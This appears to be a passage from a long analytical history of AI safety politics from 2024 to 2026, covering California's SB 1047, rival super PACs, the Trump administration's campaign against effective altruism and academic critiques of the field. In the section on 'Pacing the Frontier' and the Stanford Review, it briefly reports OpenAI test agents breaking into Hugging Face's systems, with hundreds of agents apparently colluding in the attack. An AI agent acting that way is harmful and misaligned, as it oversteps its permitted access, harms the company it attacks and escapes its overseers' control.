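The researchers also had a theory that faster progress could be safer. If chips and know-how accumulated unused, somebody might later exploit them all at once and cause a dangerous jump, so it would be better to use them as they became available. Ngo objects that each researcher applied this theory to the input they happened to be working on and assumed that a shortage of some other input would still hold AI back. As safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, fewer shortages remained to slow AI down.

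Christiano has replied that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT, because training on examples of good conversation would have had much the same effect. Ngo answers with OpenAI's finding that people preferred the outputs of a small model trained with feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times larger trained without it. Ngo's argument is stronger. It is less clear how much later a successful chatbot would have arrived without these researchers, because Google had strong language models of its own and investors were already interested. Ngo is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, but he is confident that people who bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

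Some readers offered a less damning explanation. They thought AI had turned out to be easier to strengthen than to align, and that any warning about its power was bound to inspire some listeners to build it. But the second point also counts against the early strategy, because it means that Bostrom and the organisers of the Singularity Summit could have foreseen that their warnings would do some harm. MIRI is partly implicated too, since for years it planned to build a self-improving AI with its own small team.

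Ngo lists four current strategies that he expects to repeat old mistakes. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply from August 2026, reproduces the list. The strategies include trusting Anthropic too much, as the field once trusted OpenAI, and trying to persuade the American government to take human-level AI much more seriously. An alarmed government might restrain the companies, or it might join the race, as the congressional commission of 2024 recommended. Campaigners for a prohibition at least tell officials how to respond, whereas the field's first warnings to Silicon Valley included no such instructions. MIRI dates the wider discussion of extinction to the success of ChatGPT, which brought these campaigners much of their audience.

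## Party politics and the Trump administration, 2024 to 2026

While MIRI and the Future of Life Institute appealed to the public, other AI safety groups sought legislation. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Its official sponsors included Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode AI, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

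The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year. If a developer failed to take reasonable care and its model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, the state could sue.

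OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Nine years earlier, Altman had told Musk that their project would support all regulation. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. Wiener dropped the proposed agency and the criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

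The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. The second objection is stronger, though Wiener had left smaller models out largely to answer the complaint that the bill would crush start-ups.

Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, was less demanding and mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. In December 2025, New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, sponsored by state assembly member Alex Bores. Supporters of SB 1047 had learned that endorsements from famous scientists, which had worked well for open letters, could not outweigh opposition from the industry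 and from senior Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi.

### Two networks of committees

The industry's investors wanted one set of light federal rules to replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The next month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz backed a new super PAC, Leading the Future. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a committee that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024 to support its allies in both parties and oppose its critics.

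Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that later filings showed the network had passed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog considers a breach of the election commission's disclosure rules.

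A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stricter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept, 2026). The condition has a limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees other donations for campaigns.

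Smaller donors came from the older community. LessWrong's readers had once been advised to avoid current politics even in examples, but in October 2025 Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked them to donate to Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan.

Sledge found from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher in June, although Public First, on the safety side, spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent only about $8 million against him. Bankman-Fried's $10 million had also failed to elect Carrick Flynn in 2022. Many people nevertheless took Bores's defeat as proof that the industry could destroy a critic, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) wrote in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Big Tech's money had "buried" him.

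### Reaching conservatives

Republicans controlled the White House and Congress from January 2025, but most people who campaigned on AI safety leaned left. In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, tried to reach others on the right by speaking about AI risks at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. He published his speech on LessWrong about ten days later, in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

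Miller argued that superintelligence would cause human extinction and ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of the speech on the last four because he had found people "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take American jobs and never assimilate, and called superintelligence a false god. He answered the objection that China would build it anyway by saying that the two countries were racing toward the same disaster and that each would stop once it recognised the danger. He wanted a worldwide shutdown and a campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize" anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

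Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member, had expected to like the speech but thought it demonised much of the AI safety community, including the rationalists. He feared that sympathetic listeners would dismiss the people who had studied the problem longest. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma, and that technical safety work often served as cover for AI companies.

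Sotala's worry was reasonable. Miller had described AI developers as "aggressively globalist" and as members of a millenarian cult, and a year later Trump's allies said much the same about people who warned of AI's dangers. They may not have taken this language from him, since it is common on the American right. But he had helped introduce his listeners to a description that fitted the rationalists as easily as OpenAI.

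Professional organisers took a less hostile approach. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the conservative Tea Party movement, works with Republicans, parents and religious leaders through the Alliance for Secure AI. In the interview *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, he told Shapira that Trump's voters support safeguards and that no amount of money from technology companies would change their minds. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter, organised by Humans First, that asked the government to vet every AI model before release.

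The White House was already considering something similar. David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, lost that post in March, and officials were drafting an order on reviewing new models, according to The Week's *AI*. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* cites reports that the order would not make tests compulsory, and that officials had changed course because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model; seeing what AI could do had apparently influenced them more than any lobbying.

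Campaigners also disagreed about how much to say publicly on other political issues. Some thought that people working on AI risk should keep quiet about housing, immigration or the Middle East, because every opinion would drive away people whose support they needed. They pointed to climate change, which became a left-wing cause partly because the fossil fuel industry wanted it to and partly because activists took up so many other causes. Others wished that the movement had joined the left years earlier, since the left's suspicion of business might have kept idealistic researchers out of AI companies. The usual reply was that an alliance against superintelligence would be hard to build with the left, because much of it thinks AI is a swindle that does not work.

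Staying quiet would probably help a little with Republicans, but they could still read what members of the movement had already written over twenty years about animals, future generations and uploaded minds.

### From "Pacing the Frontier" to the White House accord

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in response. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the government to slow down "the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The Stanford Review reports that Encode AI and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter.

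This letter came from people whose work the companies could not easily replace, whereas the 2023 pause letter had come mainly from outside them. Belfield had argued in 2020 that such people had unusual bargaining power, but the signatories asked the government to act and did not threaten to stop work.

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed his call within hours. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals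 did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down without an agreement.

On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the danger a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) described a wider effort to present effective altruists as the enemy.

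The following week, a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the network's builders.

On 29 September, a few days after the memo, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He had accepted a weak form of Amodei's first proposal, outside scrutiny, but refused any limit on speed. He showed little sign of having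 changed his mind, and the next day he again promised never to hold AI back.

### The officials' case and the replies

The officials' slogans rested partly on a belief that a slowdown would let China catch up, as *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains. Amodei could not easily dismiss this argument, because he had himself said that the lead over China could decide who controlled the most powerful AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the officials feared a fall in the stock market, which AI companies had driven up.

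They also objected to the movement's power. Sacks, who still advised Trump, described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations pushing for rules that would harm American competitiveness. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that industry committees had claimed in the spring that such rules would favour Anthropic. A rich company can afford auditors more easily than a start-up, so it was fair to ask who had paid for the advice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Many officials believe that elected leaders, not suppliers, should set such limits.

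The memo's most important charge was that the movement was disloyal, preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. This is a caricature, because counting foreigners equally does not mean ranking them above citizens, but it does point to a real conflict. A movement that gives everyone equal weight will sometimes recommend spending on people abroad, or on people not yet born, when a president's voters would rather he spent the money on them. The early organisations had professed this cosmopolitan ideal for two decades, and governments had mostly ignored it or politely agreed, but now an administration was attacking it.

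The officials' weakest claim was that the danger was a hoax. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company two months earlier, and in May Trump's own staff had thought the risk serious enough to consider reviewing new models. Effective altruism also could not explain why Altman and Musk, who had just fought each other in court, both supported Amodei. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar of the defence contractor Palantir compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Hibbard had made a similar comparison about the Singularity Institute, but he was complaining that it wanted too little government.

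Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay inspired effective altruism, at first thought the Defense Department's slogan was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he pointed to the charity evaluator GiveWell, which estimates that the $2.6 billion it has directed to charities will save more than 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026). These are good answers to the claim that effective altruists care only about robots and shrimp, but they do not address the officials' complaint about AI policy, where a small share of the movement's money had bought considerable influence.

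Anthropic's leaders distanced themselves from effective altruism. Dario Amodei says he is not an effective altruist, and his sister Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology". These statements may be sincere, but effective altruism has no membership list to check them against. The company also still has ties to the movement through Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, who now works there.

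Some critics on the left were just as hostile to effective altruism. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had adopted the movement to justify its own wealth and power, whereas the Trump administration was accusing the movement of obstructing that elite.

The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and notes that hostility to AI appeared to grow after the attacks began. Coxon's warning and the news about rogue agents probably contributed more to this than the memes did.

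### The Stanford Review's claim of a coordinated campaign

In October *The Stanford Review*, a student publication, made the fullest version of the charge, claiming that effective altruists had planned the July letter, Coxon's resignation and the pressure for a slowdown as a single campaign, and had "manipulated" the Hugging Face attack to win support for it.

Many of the ties the *Review* lists are documented. Encode AI, which helped with the employees' letter, takes money from the Future of Life Institute and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker that Jaan Tallinn finances. Both funders also support Redwood Research, which investigated the attack with the testing organisation METR. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, used to work for a grant-maker that received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. The *Review* also says that Anthropic is the main funder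 of the nonprofit that supplies most of the money for one Public First committee. If so, Anthropic should explain how this fits with its ban on spending its gift on elections.

The other ties the article lists mean very little. One is an Effective Altruism Forum account, which anyone can open, and another is a former romantic relationship. The article also says that Anthropic gave money to Lieu and to Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced another AI bill the same day. Companies may not give directly to federal candidates, so the money must have come from employees or a company political committee, and such gifts are common.

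Some of its facts are wrong or incomplete:

- It says that Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute and leads it now. He was one of five founders, and Anthony Aguirre is its executive director.
- It says that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.
- It traces Hedley and his colleague Steven Adler to effective altruism but omits that both had worked at OpenAI, which gave them a more obvious reason to care about what OpenAI's agents had done.

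The evidence of planning is strongest for Coxon's resignation. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning from a new account with no followers, and Encode's top lawyer shared the post within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly arranged publicity in advance, and some campaigners may have known about his plans. But people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and the timing does not show who else was involved or connect him to the July letter.

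The rest of the argument infers a plan from personal ties and shared donors, which almost any group of experts in a field this small would have. The *Review* has similar ties, since Peter Thiel co-founded it and David Sacks once edited it, but these do not show that Sacks ordered the article. Advocacy groups are also supposed to respond quickly when events help their cause. The serious question is whether they told the public who was paying them, and the *Review* found most of its information about their funding in public records.

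### The midterm elections

By the autumn the industry's network had become cautious. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, with $34 million left. Only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman had withdrawn a promised second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

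| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, other safety donors |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are a poor guide to influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed people who were going to win anyway. Its largest gamble failed when Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in South Carolina. Two committees had together spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state regulation. Public First's winners included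 Wiener, who won the San Francisco seat of Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047. Musk spent more than $445 million, far more than either network.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor, but more named corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration. Voters backed restrictions on data centres in 44 of 45 local and state ballots. Most of those campaigns were about noise, the environment and electricity bills. Companies that cannot build in one state can also build in another.

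The new members who want a pause in AI development, such as Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, mostly belong to the Democrats' progressive wing. Those who urged silence on other causes had hoped to prevent this kind of partisan division. The division is incomplete, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn also want stricter rules.

*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruist movement, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill would need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto by Trump. The charity therefore suggests starting with measures that both parties like, such as protecting AI models from Chinese theft, and attaching others to bills that Congress has to pass. Leading the Future needs only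 to prevent those majorities, and it has said it will spend again in 2028.

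## What outside studies and critics found

The White House memo and *The Stanford Review* treated AI safety as one network with one aim. Two years earlier, academic researchers had described the field in similar but milder terms after studying how its members recruit people and decide what counts as knowledge. Other critics traced the field's beliefs to eugenics or disputed its reasoning about risk.

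### An epistemic community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) asked how the community forms and sustains itself, and examined four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. To show how these work together, they imagined a student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and studies safety papers on the forums in her spare time.

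Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the AI safety community's activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that human-level AI may arrive within ten years makes a career in safety look urgent. Career advisers then send people to research groups, which share their papers on forums that forecasters read. Ahmed and her colleagues attribute part of the field's recent growth to Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. However, one of the fund's prizes does not suggest a closed circle, because it offered up to $1.5 million to anyone whose arguments greatly changed the fund's estimates about AI. FTX collapsed before anyone could win it.

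They call the result an "epistemic community", a concept that Belfield had applied to AI researchers in 2020. The political scientist Peter Haas popularised it in 1992 to explain how experts influence international agreements, such as the one that protects the ozone layer. By his definition, the experts share values, standards for judging evidence, beliefs about what causes the problem, and a policy goal. Officials who do not understand a new problem turn to such a group, and the group's description of the problem limits which solutions they consider.

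Ahmed and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires shared values and methods of producing knowledge but no shared policy. AI safety clearly meets it. It is less clear that the field meets Haas's definition, since people who want a worldwide halt use the same forums as people who work at Anthropic. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews in which 17 experts answered a standard list of questions, found the field more divided than outsiders might expect. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of coauthorship across 200 safety papers, found that over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network, though people who write papers together can still disagree about what governments should do.

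The study has other limits. Ahmed and her colleagues chose the four activities because they considered them central, and they did not examine other communities in depth. Most research fields have mentors, prizes and favourite websites, so the study cannot show how unusual this one is. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that had a critical purpose. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) says the editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists restrict what computer scientists can publish. The issue's purpose probably affected which questions the researchers asked, though it does not make their observations wrong.

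Ahmed has since gone further in a podcast interview, Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. The episode notes describe a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. That description fits Aschenbrenner's essays but is a poor fit for the Singularity Institute, which was in a hurry in 2000 because of nanotechnology, and for MIRI's draft agreement, which would have China and the United States lead together.

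A related criticism is that the field rarely has outsiders check its work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world outside the universities, researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside test of its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations or the risks that remained. One person coded all ten, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The study also had no matching sample of ordinary AI papers, so it is unclear whether alignment research is checked less often than other AI research.

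### The argument that the movements descend from eugenics

The same issue of *First Monday* carried Gebru and Torres's full argument about the TESCREAL bundle, their name for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here mostly means the hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space, a hope Ben Goertzel set out in a 2010 manifesto.

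Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build a machine that can do everything. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their answer in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*: the values behind much of this goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They offer several kinds of evidence:

- Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.
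- The first eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Transhumanists hope to improve it through genetic engineering and other new technology, which Gebru and Torres consider a second wave of the same project.
- People in these movements rely heavily on IQ and rank people by intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risk included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, and his 1996 email claimed racial differences in intelligence.
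- The same people and donors recur across the seven movements.
- The movements share a story in which technology leads either to paradise or to extinction. Gebru and Torres argue that the fear of extinction encourages believers to build the technology first, when it might have stopped them.

In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres draws on this history to argue that both sides of the public debate about AI, the enthusiasts and the people who predict doom, come from the same intellectual tradition.

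Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. As Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, companies promise a "safe" general AI, but nobody can build a safe system without defining what it is for. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but nobody can list everything a general AI will do. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with narrow, stated purposes. Their position is close to MIRI's present demand that nobody build a superintelligence, although they regard MIRI's founders as part of the problem.

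### Replies to the TESCREAL argument

One reply is that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed regression, the standard method for measuring how one quantity varies with another. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who also helped found modern statistics, were eugenicists too. Researchers who measure racial bias in AI routinely use these men's methods, and nobody thinks their results are false for that reason. Likewise, Huxley's society memberships are not evidence about whether people could lose control of a superhuman AI, which depends on the AI itself.

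A movement's origins can still matter if a bad assumption survives from them. The obvious candidate is the belief that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky does use such a scale, but he put a dull person and Einstein close together on it, so it is of little use for ranking human beings. Bostrom raised a worry about fertility in his article but dismissed it, reasoning that evolution works so slowly that other developments would make the question irrelevant. His 1996 email is much harder to excuse. It is evidence about Bostrom at 23 and the mailing list that received it, but much weaker evidence about the movement, since most of its later members never read it.

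Another reply is that movements can share members without sharing an ideology. In nineteenth-century America, many of the same people campaigned against slavery, against alcohol and for women's right to vote, but a person could support any one of these causes and reject the others. James Hughes, the social-democratic transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh made a similar complaint in a 2023 essay that compared the TESCREAL argument to a conspiracy theory. Globaia, a site that presents the paper's argument to general readers, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. This caveat makes the argument fairer to individuals but the bundle less useful for explaining what they do, since people can hardly act on an ideology they have never encountered.

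The most serious difficulty is that people grouped under the TESCREAL label disagree about policy. A bundle of beliefs that is used to explain both why Altman builds advanced AI and why Yudkowsky wants governments to forbid it explains neither choice. Torres can answer that both men hope superintelligence will one day create a utopia. This is true, as MIRI's leaders still think it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. The acronym therefore describes a shared hope quite well, but people with that hope have favoured anarcho-capitalism, public subsidies, an arms race with China and a treaty with China.

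### Who effective altruists are

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, regularly surveys people in the movement, and its results help to test how far the earlier movements' politics survived in the later ones. About 3,500 people responded in 2022. Roughly two thirds were men, about three quarters were white, and the typical respondent was around 30. About three quarters placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and fewer than one in twenty on the right or centre-right.

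Fewer than a tenth of the effective altruists polled called themselves libertarian, while 56% of Extropians chose libertarian or anarchist labels in the 2002 poll. Both polls relied on volunteers, and effective altruists include many people who work on poverty or farm animals and have no interest in AI, but the difference is too large to be explained by who happened to reply. The later movement clearly did not inherit the Extropians' politics, though it may have inherited their hopes for technology.

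The members' politics also do not predict what the movement's institutions did. Open Philanthropy argued in 2016 that regulating AI would probably do harm, a view more common on the right, and later paid for fellows in the offices of both parties. Its reasons concerned timing and the state of the technology, which a question about left-right politics does not measure.

The demographic figures are more directly relevant to the promise to serve all humanity. A group of mostly young, white men can sincerely want to benefit everyone and still misjudge what other people fear or need. The survey cannot show whether that happened, but comparing the field's research topics with those of other researchers is a partial test.

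### The gap between safety and ethics research

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions, mostly in systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often ethics researchers work with safety researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

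One study of collaborations among AI safety and AI ethics researchers found that 83.1% were within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both if every link is within safety, within ethics or between the two. For each link between the fields, there would then be about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83%, would be within one field.

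This calculation seems to have no category for people who do both kinds of work, yet 51% of authors in the network had published on both, so the divide is less stark than the headline figure suggests. There is still a divide, because two groups of roughly these sizes would have only about half their links within one field if people chose collaborators at random. Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels.

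The claim that a few people connect the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Shuffling the field labels lowered that figure only to 52.9%, so most of the effect arises because a few people in any such network have very many co-authors.

The study's "safety" papers also include work from outside the organisations in this history, such as research on making image classifiers harder to fool, by people who may never have heard of MIRI. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a narrower definition, limited to misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking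 ethics papers, which numbered 1,213 in 2025.

Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because catastrophic risk on its own did not count, so an abstract about preventing AI from killing everyone would have been counted as not mentioning harm to people. The figures on race are harder to explain this way. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities, even though other papers had found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions assigned most research on bias to ethics, so they also checked the words that authors used. Of 254 papers about race, three described the harm as a matter of safety.

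They conclude that whether a harm is treated as a catastrophe or as mere bias depends on who suffers it. That is one interpretation of the counts, but others also fit. A researcher might leave race out because a colleague already studies it, because she never thought about it, or because she thinks extinction threatens everyone equally. The result for Black users whose language a filter blocks would be the same in each case, but the remedy would differ.

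The study also found, awkwardly for the field, that only 28 safety papers dealt with keeping control of AI systems, deception by those systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Most studied how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. The study left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, so 28 is certainly too low for the field as a whole. Still, the finding suggests that the topics safety organisations raise with legislators are largely different from those conference reviewers read about.

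### AlgorithmWatch's objections

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin and Zurich, objected to how the field reasons about the future. In the group's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they take long-term risks seriously but reject longtermism's way of ranking them.

The first is determinism. Once people assume superintelligence is coming, they ask how to align it and stop asking whether anyone should build it. This criticism fits OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have used inevitability as a reason to build, but not the movement's campaigners. Loi and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's article in *Time* as a pessimistic example of determinism, but he was asking governments to shut the work down, which would be pointless if nothing could stop it.

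Loi and his colleagues also object to false precision. A coin has a known chance of landing heads because people have tossed many coins, whereas a probability of extinction from AI is only somebody's judgement. If a longtermist multiplies a 1% guess by a nearly endless number of future lives, the result outweighs any benefit to people alive now. They are right that such a sum can justify almost anything. They also warn that human rights abuses can weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone, a danger that such calculations tend to miss.

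If Ord's estimate of a one in ten risk is anywhere near right, the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act. The estimate may be badly wrong, but a government that refuses to use any estimate still has to decide how much to spend on the problem.

The third criticism is that preventing extinction looks like a neutral goal, because nobody favours extinction, but tends to leave out rights such as privacy or a fair hearing, which are hard to include in the same calculation. Cremer and Kemp had made a similar point from inside the field. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the assumptions behind warnings about existential risk. They likewise want regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how organisations use AI.

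Loi and colleagues add that longtermism suits AI companies because it focuses on dangers that cost them nothing today. That is plausible for research grants and voluntary pledges, but hard to reconcile with the companies' opposition to SB 1047 or with MIRI's proposal to outlaw every new model on the scale of the companies' current ones.

These objections reflect a fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, a foundation with a fixed budget has less to spend on present harms if it spends more on existential risk, and no one ran the experiment on foundations.

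### How far beliefs influenced policy

The critics disagree about how much the movement achieved. Ahmed and colleagues wrote that its members' jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations ensure that they will continue to have a say in debates about AI. Loi and colleagues pointed to Senator Heinrich, who took on an Open Philanthropy fellow in 2022, the year before Schumer chose the senator to help lead the Senate's work on AI. By contrast, *Existential Risk*, Kalish's thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, set out to explain why the movement had failed to gain lasting influence in either country.

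These accounts are compatible, since people can be heard and still lose the argument. Kalish blames competition between the great powers for making both governments unwilling to restrain their own companies. But both countries in the thesis were part of that competition, so it has no case without it to compare. The European Union, which passed a binding AI law in 2024, would have been a useful comparison.

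Heinrich may have wanted a fellow because he already cared about AI, and Schumer may have chosen him for the same reason. Politico's reports on the fellowships left this question of cause open. The growth in safety papers is also hard to interpret. Silva and Oduro link the field's rise to political and financial influence, and the number of papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, after large grants and the Bletchley summit. But the increase also came after the release of ChatGPT, when researchers who had never taken money from effective altruists began to study language models.

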